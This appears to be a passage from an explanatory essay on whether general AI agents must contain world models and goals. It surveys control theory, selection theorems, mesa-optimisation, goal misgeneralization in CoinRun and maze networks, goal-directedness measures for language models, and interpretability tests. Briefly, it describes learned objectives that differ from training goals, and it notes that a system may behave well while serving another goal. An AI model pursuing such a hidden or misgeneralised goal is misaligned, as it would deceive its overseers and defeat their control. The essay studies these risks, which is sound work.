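Researchers have separately asked whether controlling a system requires a model of it. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their regulator responds to a system's state, and the state and response together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes that outcome as predictable as possible.

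Conant and Ashby's theorem is much weaker than its title suggests. It shows that the best regulator, if it avoids needless complexity, always responds to the same state in the same way. They counted this mapping from states to responses as a model of the system. But as Richens and colleagues note, the mapping could assign the same response to every state. A fan that always ran at one speed would count as a model of the room if that speed kept the temperature steadiest.

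In 2021 John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, repaired the theorem by changing the task. His regulator first receives data about the system and chooses what to store. It is given a goal only later, and must then act using what it stored. Wentworth showed that if the possible goals are varied enough, the stored information must include the probability of every state of the system, given the data. The goals are varied enough if, for any two different sets of probabilities, at least one goal calls for different actions.

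Suppose a woman hears the weather forecast in the morning and leaves a note for her husband, who won't find out what he has to decide until the evening. If the only possible decision is whether to take an umbrella, and he takes one whenever the chance of rain is above 30%, she only has to write yes or no. If he may face any of nine decisions, with thresholds at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, she has to write which of ten bands the chance falls in. If the threshold could be anywhere, she has to write the exact chance of rain, and the note then contains nothing about umbrellas or any other purpose.

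This agrees with the value-equivalence results, where a model that must serve enough different goals has to be the true one. It supports the idea that a general agent needs goal-neutral knowledge. However, Wentworth's conclusion covers the information that the regulator stores but not the form it takes, since the note could give the chance of rain in words, figures or code.

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd worked out how much information a regulator needs. Suppose a dial is equally likely to be at any of eight positions, and a machine can turn it by any number of steps. If the machine can't see the dial, turning it doesn't make its position any more predictable. To bring the dial to zero every time, the machine needs three bits of information, enough to tell the eight positions apart. If it can see only which half of the dial the pointer is in, it can at best reduce the eight possible positions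 to four. The theorem is about knowing the state of the world at one moment, which a machine could do without being able to predict anything.

The internal model principle, which the control engineers Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham developed in the 1970s, is about how the world changes. Suppose a car with cruise control needs 10 extra units of throttle on a long hill. If the controller adds 5 units for every km/h of lost speed, the car has to stay 2 km/h too slow, because at the right speed it would get no extra throttle. A controller that also keeps a running total of past errors can bring the car back to the right speed. The total goes on supplying the 10 units after the error has gone, so it corresponds to the steepness of the hill. If the road rises and falls in a regular wave, the controller has to generate a matching wave to hold the right speed.

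This comes closer to a fact about internal structure, since the controller must contain something that changes as the disturbance does. But the general version of the principle assumes that the system is already in a good state and that the controller runs on its own while the system stays there. It doesn't explain how a system gets from a bad state to a good one, which is most of what we want from an agent. Its notion of a model is also loose. Two accurate clocks in different towns would each count as a model of the other because they always match, even though moving the hands of one has no effect on the other.

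### The lookup table

A program can play well from stored replies without any search, like the chess table in the opening section. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) gives an example in which a change of rules distinguishes such a program from one that searches. Both play noughts and crosses identically under the usual rules. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the searching program, given the new rules, still plays perfectly, but the table will lose to almost anyone.

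The table needs no representation of winning, but somebody who wanted to win, or a program searching for winning moves, had to fill it in. A goal-directed process therefore produced the table, but that process was outside the player. An insect's reflexes may be similar, with natural selection in place of the person or program.

A selection theorem lets us infer something about a system's structure from the behaviour it was selected for. John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) proposed a research programme to find such results. His *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) describes the theorem that he and others most want to prove. It would show that a system that reliably steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. Thomas Kwa had offered $5,000 for a proof.

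Wentworth defines a search process as a part of the system that can take in any of a broad range of goals and return a plan. It must be mostly isolated from the rest of the system, so that only goals go in and only plans come out. The world model is a separate part that takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. Wentworth does not accept coherence theorems or the good regulator theorem as evidence of this structure, because they show only that a system behaves like one with these parts. He also rejects proofs that assume a world with no hidden state, because the real world has hidden state.

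A limit on size might rule out the lookup table. Suppose an agent receives one of two signals at each step. After 40 steps there are 2⁴⁰ possible sequences, or about 1.1 trillion, and the table needs a row for each. A much smaller system that still performs well must exploit some regularity in the world. The hope is that as tasks get longer and more varied, the only small systems that can do them all will be those with a world model and a search process.

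The limit must be loose enough that something within it can perform well, and the tasks must be varied enough that simple tricks fail. For example, if the only task is to get out of a maze with no loops, the very short rule "keep your hand on the left wall" always works, and it involves no model of the maze. Researchers who took up the problem in 2024 and 2025 were still working out how to state it precisely.

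A reader of Wentworth's post gave a different kind of counterexample, an agent that mixes modelling and planning together. It starts with a plan, generates possible world models at random, and scores each one by how well it fits the data. It then adjusts the plan slightly to suit each model, adjusting more for models that scored well, and repeats the process. The agent never stores its overall view of the world, but the reader argued that it should end up with the same plan as an agent that first works out what the world is like and then plans.

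This agent would generally need more computation than one with separate parts, so efficiency may favour separate parts. The same reader imagined a computer that sends out robots every day and makes more copies of the ones that collected the most. The system improves, though it is hard to say where its world model is. Engineers could speed up this improvement by training a network to predict how well each design would do, then searching for designs with high predicted performance. The system would then have a clear world model and a clear search process. A proof along these lines would need to limit computation as well as size, and it would show that separate parts are the efficient solution but not the only possible one.

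In a review of *Selection Theorems*, a reader writing as DragonGod questioned whether "agent" is the right category. Language models trained only on prediction are powerful but don't fit that category well, so a theorem about agents might not apply to them.

### What a general agent must know

Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is good at many long tasks, its choices must contain an accurate model of its world. For such an agent, the roboticist Rodney Brooks can't have been entirely right when he argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model. He thought a robot could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without learning an internal representation of its surroundings.

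The environment has a finite number of states. For each state and action, there is a fixed probability p of moving to each possible next state. The agent can always see which state it is in, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other.

The simplest goal is to be in one of a set of states, or to take a certain action in one of them, either now, at the next step or eventually. These goals can form a sequence, whose depth n is the number of goals in it. A goal can also be a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The repair takes a series of steps that must all succeed, so if it is difficult, the robot should look for the engineer.

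The agent is goal-conditioned: it takes in a goal and the history so far and returns an action. For every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the failure rate. If the best agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this one must succeed at least 0.9 × 80% = 72% of the time. The definition doesn't include rewards, beliefs or the agent's design.

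The proof extracts the agent's knowledge by giving it either-or goals. Suppose the agent is a robot, and its owner wants to know how likely it is to slip when it crosses an icy bridge. She asks it to cross ten times and either slip no more than r times or slip more than r times. It must first move left if it is aiming for the first result and right if it is aiming for the second. It can't control whether it slips, so it should pick the more likely result. If the true chance of slipping is 0.3, its options are as follows.

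| r | Chance of r slips or fewer | Chance of more than r slips | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Right |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

A perfect robot switches from right to left at r = 3, which shows that the chance of slipping is about 3 in 10. With 100 crossings, it would switch at r = 30, which would give a more precise estimate. By repeating this for every state, action and next state, the woman could build a complete model of the robot's world without looking inside the robot or seeing that world herself.

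The woman learns less from a less competent robot. If δ is 0.4, the robot may choose the worse option whenever that option's chance of success is at least 0.6 times the better one's. At r = 2, the better option has a 0.62 chance of success and the worse one has a 0.38 chance. Since 0.6 × 0.62 = 0.37, the robot may choose the worse option. It might therefore change direction at r = 2, and the woman would then estimate the chance of slipping as 0.2.

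Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate p̂ is never further from the true probability p than

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an agent with δ = 0.1 and an event with p = 0.5, the largest possible error is 0.24 when n = 11 and 0.075 when n = 101. Longer goals can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best possible agent on goals of depth 1,001 has a largest possible error of 0.071.

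For rare events, the largest possible error can exceed the probability itself. If p = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, for example, the error can be as large as 0.015. The agent could therefore act as if the event never happened and still be as competent as the theorem requires. A robot that slips once in 100 crossings may not need to know that it can slip, unless its goals are long enough for rare slips to matter.

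The agent also doesn't have to be good at every possible goal, because the proof uses only a small set of either-or goals, whose number grows in proportion to n. Richens and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why training on a few simple tasks can produce abilities that nobody trained for. To do well at the simple tasks, the system has to learn enough about the world to make many other tasks possible in principle.

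An experiment tested the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. The agents were trained on records of random behaviour, and those with more training data could handle longer goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The method still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This result is encouraging, but the test world was very small compared with the ones in which we would want to use the method.

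### Short horizons, chance and hidden states

The theorem applies only to agents that can achieve goals requiring several steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at one-step goals without its choices revealing any of the probabilities. Suppose a lamp has two switches, and an agent wants light. It should press the first switch if the two work 90% and 20% of the time, but also if they work 60% and 50% of the time. Its choice tells us which switch is better, but not how reliable either is. To choose between two successes in a row with the first switch and one success with the second, the agent would need to know more than which switch is better.

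*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random. Such an agent could answer every either-or question by tossing a coin. It would then always have at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing, so the proof requires δ to be below 0.5. The limit on the error is also higher. With p = 0.5 and 100 visits to the state in question, the limit is 0.079 for δ = 0.1 and 0.12 for δ = 0.4.

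Cifuentes also found simpler questions that are enough for an agent that doesn't act at random. Suppose the robot on the bridge would rather aim for three safe crossings in a row than for one slip, but would rather aim for one slip than for four safe crossings in a row. If it is a perfect agent, the first choice shows that p, the chance of slipping, is at most (1 − p)³, and therefore at most 0.318. The second shows that p is at least (1 − p)⁴, and therefore at least 0.276. Being able to estimate p from such simple questions weakens the objection that the theorem applies only to agents with impossibly broad abilities.

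His most surprising result is that the theorem still holds when the agent can't see which state it is in, even if every state looks the same. It holds because the goals have no deadline. A blindfolded robot that wanders at random will eventually cross the bridge ten times, so it only needs knowledge for its first move, when it chooses which outcome to aim for. Cifuentes points out that the theorem might fail if the agent also had to be quick.

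He also points out that the goals are about the true state of the world, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If they were about what the agent observes, it might not have to learn the world's probabilities. If everything looked the same to an agent, it could satisfy every goal about appearances while knowing nothing about the bridge. So what an agent must know depends on what its goals are about, even when it has many.

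The same is true in the original theorem. The proof recovers the chance of slipping on the bridge by using goals that mention the bridge and slipping. Like the door robot that ignored the lamp, an agent may know nothing about features that none of its goals depend on. The theorem takes the list of states as given and doesn't explain how an agent comes to distinguish them, which is the main question for the encoding claim.

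An agent also needs less knowledge to pursue many goals in a world that stays the same than to cope with changes to that world. In 2024 Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that can adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. Suppose a switch turns on two lamps, one of which gets its power through the other. To light both, an agent only has to know that the switch works. If somebody unplugs one lamp, the agent also has to know which lamp depends on the other.

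### The goal is an input

Richens and colleagues compare their method with two familiar problems. Planning derives actions from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its behaviour and a world model. Their method infers the world model from the agent's behaviour and its goal. The woman with the robot already knows its goals because she supplied them.

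The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a general agent has a standing goal. An agent could satisfy every condition even if it did nothing until it was given a task and forgot the task once it had finished. The model the method recovers is also the same whichever goals the agent has to serve next. This is the best theoretical support so far for the view that general competence requires goal-neutral knowledge.

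It supports only a claim about what information the agent's policy contains, though. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous lookup table that listed a good action for every combination of goal and history could satisfy the theorem. The woman could query the table as she queried the robot and recover the same probabilities. But the table would have no separate world model and would never compare two plans. Its rows could even be sorted by goal, with the information about the bridge scattered among millions of them.

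The theorem implies that a neural network that is competent enough must contain, somewhere inside it, the information in its choices. Those choices depend on the network's internal activity, so the information must come from that activity or from the connections that produce it. Researchers have to examine the network to find out whether the information is in one place and whether anything there represents the goal.

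## What goal-directed structure would look like, and how to test for it

Researchers looking inside a competent network might find that it stores its goal separately from its knowledge, mixes the two, or contains no goal. The encoding claim is much more plausible for some of these structures than for others. The structures also lead to different predictions about how the network will respond to changes.

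Suppose a robot has learned to walk from a kitchen to a red door and always takes the north corridor. We can change its surroundings by blocking the corridor. We can also change the robot by finding whatever inside it represents the door as its target and making that represent a window instead.

### Five candidate structures

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because only its designer did any searching. Humans search for ways to get what they want, so they can do things evolution never selected for, such as building computers.

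Training a network is a search for settings that score well on the developers' objective. It may sometimes produce a network that runs a search of its own, which Hubinger and colleagues call mesa-optimisation. The network's objective can then differ from the one used in training. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, the agent may go to the blue door, or it may skilfully find its way to a red object.

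If our robot has this structure, it stores a map of the building, a test for whether it has reached the door, and a procedure for comparing routes. If we block the north corridor, it should find another way, even one it has never used. If we edit the test to recognise the window instead, the robot should be able to use the same map to get there. However, a robot that meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition could still search less well for the window, because it may have learned shortcuts that only help it find the door.

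In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes controlling an AI system by finding its internal concept of what we want it to pursue, finding a search process of the kind described in the previous section, and making that concept the search's target. The system would store its current target as a replaceable part, much as route-planning software stores an address. The proposal assumes that the system has a suitable concept and that its search accepts new targets.

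One critic of the proposal doubted that such a search would develop, because searching takes a lot of computation and training favours efficiency. A network might compare only ten plans, so most of its skill would lie in how it came up with those ten. If all of our robot's plans are ways to the door, changing the target to the window will only make it pick the one that ends nearest the window. Another critic gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that speeds up its search with specialised ways of judging whether a move helps it win. If its goal became having as many pawns as possible, those judgements would no longer help, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless.

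A defender replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, a search for any target can use the straight-line distance to it, ignoring the walls, as a rough guide. The disagreement is about the encoding claim, since shortcuts are stored knowledge. Straight-line distance is goal-neutral knowledge, unlike a table of endgames solved for winning. Stockfish has only ever had one goal, but training a system for many goals would favour shortcuts that those goals share.

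The defender also pointed out that people search for ways to achieve whatever they are asked to do. One colleague's job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, dealing with neighbours' complaints about a party, and shipping books abroad by Christmas. The defender conceded that most people act without much of this kind of search most of the time. People also change their subgoals as they plan, so an editor would have to set only the final target. If our robot needs a key to reach the window, it must still be able to make getting the key a subgoal.

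The system's concepts may also cause problems. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* objects that the concept an editor needs could be very fuzzy. If the robot's concept of a window included mirrors, it could search perfectly and still end up at a mirror.

A system can also act on learned values without searching. Our robot would then store an estimate of the reward from each action in each place, and take the action with the highest estimate. In the kitchen, going north might have a value of 9 and going east 4. These numbers combine facts about the building with the robot's goal. If we block the corridor, the robot may keep trying to go north until its failures lower that value. To send it to the window, we would have to change its estimates for places throughout the building, because it has no separate goal to edit. The encoding claim fits this structure well, since the stored numbers are of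 little use for any other goal.

Psychologists test for a similar difference in animals using a method called instrumental devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then make the food less attractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill. They give it the lever again, but pressing it no longer delivers food. If the rat presses less than before, it is taking account of what the food is now worth to it, but if it presses as often, it is acting from habit. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) mentions this kind of test in its review of how researchers measure goal-directedness.

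Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory describes a system with many drives. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from CHAI, a research centre where Turner was working, summarises it as a theory of how human values form. For example, when a woman sees a friend smile, her brain's reward centre strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. Over time this creates a "shard", an influence on her decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. A network trained with rewards might develop something similar.

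Our robot might have one drive that activates when it sees red and another that activates when its battery is low. After we block the corridor, its behaviour would depend on which drive was active. Near a red bucket it might go to the bucket, and with a low battery it might give up on the door and look for a charger. Editing the drive for red things would change the robot's behaviour only when that drive was active. In this structure the context activates a goal, which may then determine what knowledge the robot uses. Shards don't rule out search, since a drive could influence the choice between plans as well as between single steps.

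Finally, the robot might store responses and no goal, like the chess table that contained a reply to every position. It might respond to the plant in the hall by turning left. If we put a barrier to the left of the plant, the robot will walk into it unless it also has a response to barriers. We can rewrite its responses one at a time, but we can't give it a new goal by changing a single part.

| Structure | What it stores | How it picks an action | After we block the corridor | After we try to change the goal |
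|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with an explicit objective | A map, a test for success and a way to compare routes | Predicts where routes lead and takes the best | Finds another route | Seeks the window, perhaps badly if its shortcuts only suit the door |
| General search with a replaceable goal | A map, a general search procedure and the current target | Searches for whatever target it has | Finds another route | Plans a good route to the window |
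| Learned values without search | The expected reward for each action in each place | Takes the action with the highest value | Keeps trying the corridor until the values change | Has no separate goal to edit, so it needs new values throughout |
| Several drives triggered by context | Drives and the cues that activate them | Combines the influence of the active drives | Depends on the cues it meets | Changes only where the edited drive is active |
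| Stored responses | A response for each situation | Gives the stored response | Fails unless it has a suitable response | Has no goal to edit |

These are predictions about pure cases, and a real network may combine several structures. MuZero, for instance, uses both search and learned preferences about which moves to try. Training can also hide the differences. If a robot with learned values encountered barriers in hundreds of buildings during training, it may walk round a new barrier as smoothly as a robot that searches. To tell the structures apart, researchers need to test the system with changes that its training didn't prepare it for.

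### Measuring goals from behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build on Dennett's idea by measuring how much it helps us to predict a system's behaviour if we credit it with a goal. For a single decision, they give each action a a number U(a), its expected value for some candidate goal, and predict that the agent will choose a with probability

p(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / Σ exp(β × U(a′))

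The sum covers all the available actions, and β represents how reliably the agent pursues the goal. If β is 0, it chooses at random, and if β is very large, it nearly always takes the best action. The measure uses whichever β predicts the agent's real choices best. Its score is the average of

log₂ p(a) − log₂(1/n)

where n is the number of actions and 1/n is the probability of each action if the agent chooses at random. With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits. In tasks with several decisions, U also has to take account of what the agent may do later, and the scores for the decisions are added together.

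Suppose an agent picks the better of two options 90% of the time. If the better option is worth 1 and the worse one −1, the best value of β is about 1.1, which gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The agent's score is then

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits

An agent that tosses a coin scores 0, and one that always picks the better option scores 1. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse that goes towards cheese 80% of the time scores about 0.28 bits. A mouse that goes away from the cheese 80% of the time gets the same score, because its choices are just as predictable from whether they lead to the cheese.

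When researchers don't know the goal, they can try many candidates and use the one that predicts best. This could make the measure meaningless, because any behaviour maximises some utility function, as the twitching of Shah's robot does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing in advance which outcomes a goal can be about. For example, if goals can only be about where the robot ends up, a utility function that rewards each twitch is not a candidate. If goals can be about the agent's own actions, any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the highest possible score.

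MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small simulated world, where an agent had to reach a target without falling off a cliff and wind sometimes blew it off course. As they made the agent act more randomly, scores fell towards 0. They also enlarged the target and measured agents that reached it optimally. Scores for the true goal fell, since hitting a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But scores for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agents headed for the nearest part of the target and so appeared to be aiming only for that part. The measure can therefore find a goal narrower than the one the agent was trained for.

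It can also fail to distinguish a subgoal from a final goal. If a woman can get to her office only by the 8.15 train, her behaviour will score at least as high for catching the train as for reaching the office. MacDermott and colleagues prove this for any intermediate condition through which all of an agent's influence on its goal must pass. An observer could therefore mistake catching the train for her final goal. To settle the question, the observer would have to see what she does when the train isn't necessary, for example when someone offers her a lift to work.

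### Separating effort from ability

An agent can also score badly because it lacks the ability to reach its goal. A weak chess player may want to win as much as a grandmaster does. Everitt and colleagues therefore compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result with its abilities − random result)

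They tested language models on tasks with simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%, so it needs to measure the blocks several times. To find out how well a model measures, the researchers first asked it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated how high its towers would be if it measured every block equally well and chose the tallest two.

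Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres in height, and the simulation shows that a model measures well enough to build towers averaging 17.4 centimetres. If its real towers average 16.2 centimetres, its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15) / (17.4 − 15) = 0.5. A second model that is worse at measuring might be able to average only 16.2 centimetres. If its real towers reach that average, it scores 1, because it has used all its ability.

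In the other three tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one version, they received the heights and only had to find the best arrangement. In another, they also had to build the towers, while the program changed 20% of their actions at random and sometimes showed them an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. In the last, they also had to measure the blocks.

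Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall somewhat short on the tasks that involved measuring. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but didn't. Encouraging the models to "really go for it" improved their results, but not to the level their abilities allowed.

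These results count against a strong version of the use claim. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the relevant knowledge and mentioned it but did not act on it, so its goal didn't fully determine how it used that knowledge. However, the models may have had competing goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained them to give short answers, which would discourage repeated measurement. The tests cover only goals the models were given, and the models are now old, so the method is of more lasting interest than the scores.

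The method also assumes that a model understands how the small tasks fit together. If it doesn't, a failure of planning will look like a lack of effort. The model must also try harder on the small tasks than on the larger one. If it is equally careless on both, the researchers will underestimate its ability and it will appear fully goal-directed. Still, the models ranked in much the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable about them. All but the Gemini models also ranked in a similar order on a test where a tower collapsed and the model could rebuild it or give up.

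Other researchers measure how stable a goal is. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari of whether a system keeps to its goal when instructions are ambiguous or somebody tries to redirect it. On the test's scale, a system at level 0 has no goal representation and only reacts, one at level 1 can restate a goal but is easily redirected, and one at level 2 maintains a goal within a single context. The test is useful for telling whether a given goal lasts, but behaviour can't establish that a level 0 system has no goal representation, because a system may represent a goal and still be too weak or too distracted to pursue it.

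### What behaviour leaves open

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One problem is deciding how specifically to describe a goal. If a mouse runs to some cheese, it may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese right now, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter could replace the cheese with bread to rule out some of these, but finer distinctions would always remain. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a chosen model fits the system, not a property of the system itself.

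They are right that a score depends on which goals and outcomes the researcher considers, and MacDermott and colleagues accept this. But that doesn't make attributing goals arbitrary. We can learn that a mouse prefers cheese to bread without knowing whether it also prefers Cheddar to Brie. Similarly, for the encoding claim we often don't need to know the exact goal, only whether the system has a part that represents some goal and whether its knowledge is separate from that part.

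*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that behaviour can be an unreliable guide even when we know an agent's goal exactly. It describes an imaginary medical AI that chooses treatments to make as many patients as possible healthy. The AI knows precisely how each treatment affects its present patients, but this knowledge fits two different models of how the treatments work, which disagree about what would happen if the patients also took a drug that fixed their blood pressure.

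| Treatment | Patients who become healthy now, in both models | With the extra drug, in one model | With the extra drug, in the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 in 5 | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| B | 3 in 5 | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

The AI chooses treatment B for its present patients whichever model it has learned. With the extra drug, it would choose B under one model and A under the other, and we can't tell which from any amount of data about its choices for the present patients. So when an agent's behaviour changes after the world changes, we may have been wrong about its beliefs rather than its goal. In Hubinger and colleagues' maze, an agent that goes to a red object might want red things, or it might want doors and believe that anything red is a door.

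Bellot and colleagues derive limits on what an observer can conclude about an agent's choices in a new environment. If the agent has learned to predict the effects of its actions in several environments, data from all of them can narrow down its possible choices. If the observer is told that something has changed but not how, it cannot rule out any choice. The same is true if the agent may be pursuing a substitute goal and the observer does not know how that goal relates to the intended one. If the two goals are known to be closely related, the observer can make some predictions, though they are less precise.

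Their results assume that the agent chooses the best action according to some world model, so the uncertainty is even greater for an agent that might only have stored responses. Tests in new situations are still worth doing because each one can rule out some explanations. But a system that understands its situation may behave well to serve a different goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives this risk as one reason to examine internal representations as well as behaviour.

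### Reading information and changing it

Suppose researchers train a probe to read the red door's position from our robot's internal activity, and it is correct 95% of the time. Any part of the network that keeps most of the robot's camera image will also keep the door's position, so the probe would succeed even if the robot only followed stored responses to the plants along its route. Similarly, a passenger can read the outside temperature on a car's dashboard, but the temperature reading may have no effect on how the car drives.

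Researchers can make such a result more informative by training the same kind of probe on the camera picture, or on the activity of an untrained network. If that probe does just as well, the robot may not have learned to represent the door. Researchers also need to vary the door's position independently of the robot's movements. If the door is always to the north, a probe that seems to detect the door's direction may instead be detecting that the robot is about to go north. These checks can't show that the robot uses the information.

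A network may represent a goal in a form that a probe can't read, so a failed probe doesn't prove that the goal is absent. Rajcic and Søgaard emphasise that different systems can pursue the same goal in different ways. A mouse looking for cheese might represent it only as "something yellow", and a probe for cheese might not detect that. They also cite a study by El-Gaby and colleagues in which mice represented their progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard interpret this as a way for a mouse to reach a goal without representing the goal itself.

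Rajcic and Søgaard tested their argument by training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then training a probe to predict a network's task from its connections. The probe did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals in capable agents, because the small networks only classified data points and had no outcome to bring about in the world. The probe also had to find a code shared by separately trained networks, whereas researchers studying one agent can look for that agent's own code. Still, the result is a reason not to expect a probe trained on one network to work on another.

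Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers record the network's activity in a run where the robot's target is a window in the south, then copy a small part of it into a run where the target is the door in the north. If the robot now goes to the window, that part of the activity influences where it goes. The part has to be small because copying all the activity would make almost any network behave as it did in the first run, whatever its structure.

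Damaging a network also changes what it does, so a change in behaviour isn't enough evidence by itself. Coherent new behaviour is much stronger evidence. If the only route to the window passes through five junctions with four exits each, a robot choosing exits at random would follow it with probability (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%. If the robot reaches the window from several starting points, and random edits of the same size only make it wander, the edit has probably changed something that works like a goal.

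The edit could have changed a belief instead. A robot that still wants the door will go south if it now believes the door is there. We can distinguish the two cases by watching what it does at the window. If the window is now its goal, it should stop. If it still wants the door, it should find no door there and look elsewhere, provided it can correct its mistake.

Even if editing the goal redirects the robot, that doesn't prove that it searches for a route. It might store a separate set of learned values for each target, and the edit might just switch it from one set to another. Researchers could test this by giving it a target it has never had, or by blocking a route in a way it has never encountered. If it still finds an efficient route, search becomes more likely. Activity that represents several possible routes and their predicted results before the robot moves would be better evidence.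 Making the best route's predicted result worse should then make the robot choose a different route.

To find out whether the robot has a standing goal, researchers would also have to follow the representation from one task to the next. Suppose the robot has reached the window and its owner asks it to fetch a cup. A probe may still find a representation of the window in the robot's activity, but that could just be a memory of where it has been. If removing the representation doesn't change how the robot fetches the cup, the window was probably only a given goal. If the robot keeps returning to the window during unrelated jobs, and stops when researchers remove the representation, it has carried that goal from one task to another.

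## Goals and plans in game-playing networks

Games are a good place to look for goals and plans in networks, because researchers can design a level to test one idea and edit a network's activity while it plays. Early experiments tested what goal a network was pursuing, and later ones found plans inside networks built without a planner.

### The coin and the cheese

In the simple video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to a random place, the agents could still navigate the level, but they often missed the coin and went to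 the end.

The more often the coin's position was random in training, the less often this happened. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level also collected coins in the rest of it. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that an agent trained with the coin at the right-hand end learned to go for the coin when it continued learning in the changed levels without any reward there.

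The agents in CoinRun, a well-known example of training that produces the wrong goal, may have had no goal. Stored responses such as "run right" and "jump over monsters" would also take them past the coin.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that steers a mouse through a maze to some cheese. In training, the cheese had always been towards the top right. A few of the network's channels, which are grids of activity laid out like the picture of the maze, track the position of the cheese. The researchers found that replacing the activity in those channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else could redirect the mouse. But when that other maze had cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead.

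This fits the structure with several drives, since the cheese and the old location in the corner both seem to attract the mouse. It is weaker evidence for a goal that researchers can replace, because the edit changed where the network located the cheese, which is closer to a belief than a goal, and didn't make the mouse look for something else.

### Looking ahead in chess

Chess requires more planning than a maze. Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, contains a network that can suggest a move from the position without running a separate search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues asked in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) whether the network looks ahead to later moves when it does this.

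Suppose the best line is to sacrifice a knight now and move the queen to an empty square, h7, two turns later. If the network judged the knight move only by the current position, its activity at h7 would have no special importance. Jenner and colleagues used activation patching on one square at a time and found that the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the choice of the present move. They also found parts of the network that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

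The test positions were carefully chosen tactical puzzles with a single best line, which are hard to solve without looking ahead. The results therefore show that the network can look ahead, but not how often it does. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several possible lines. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

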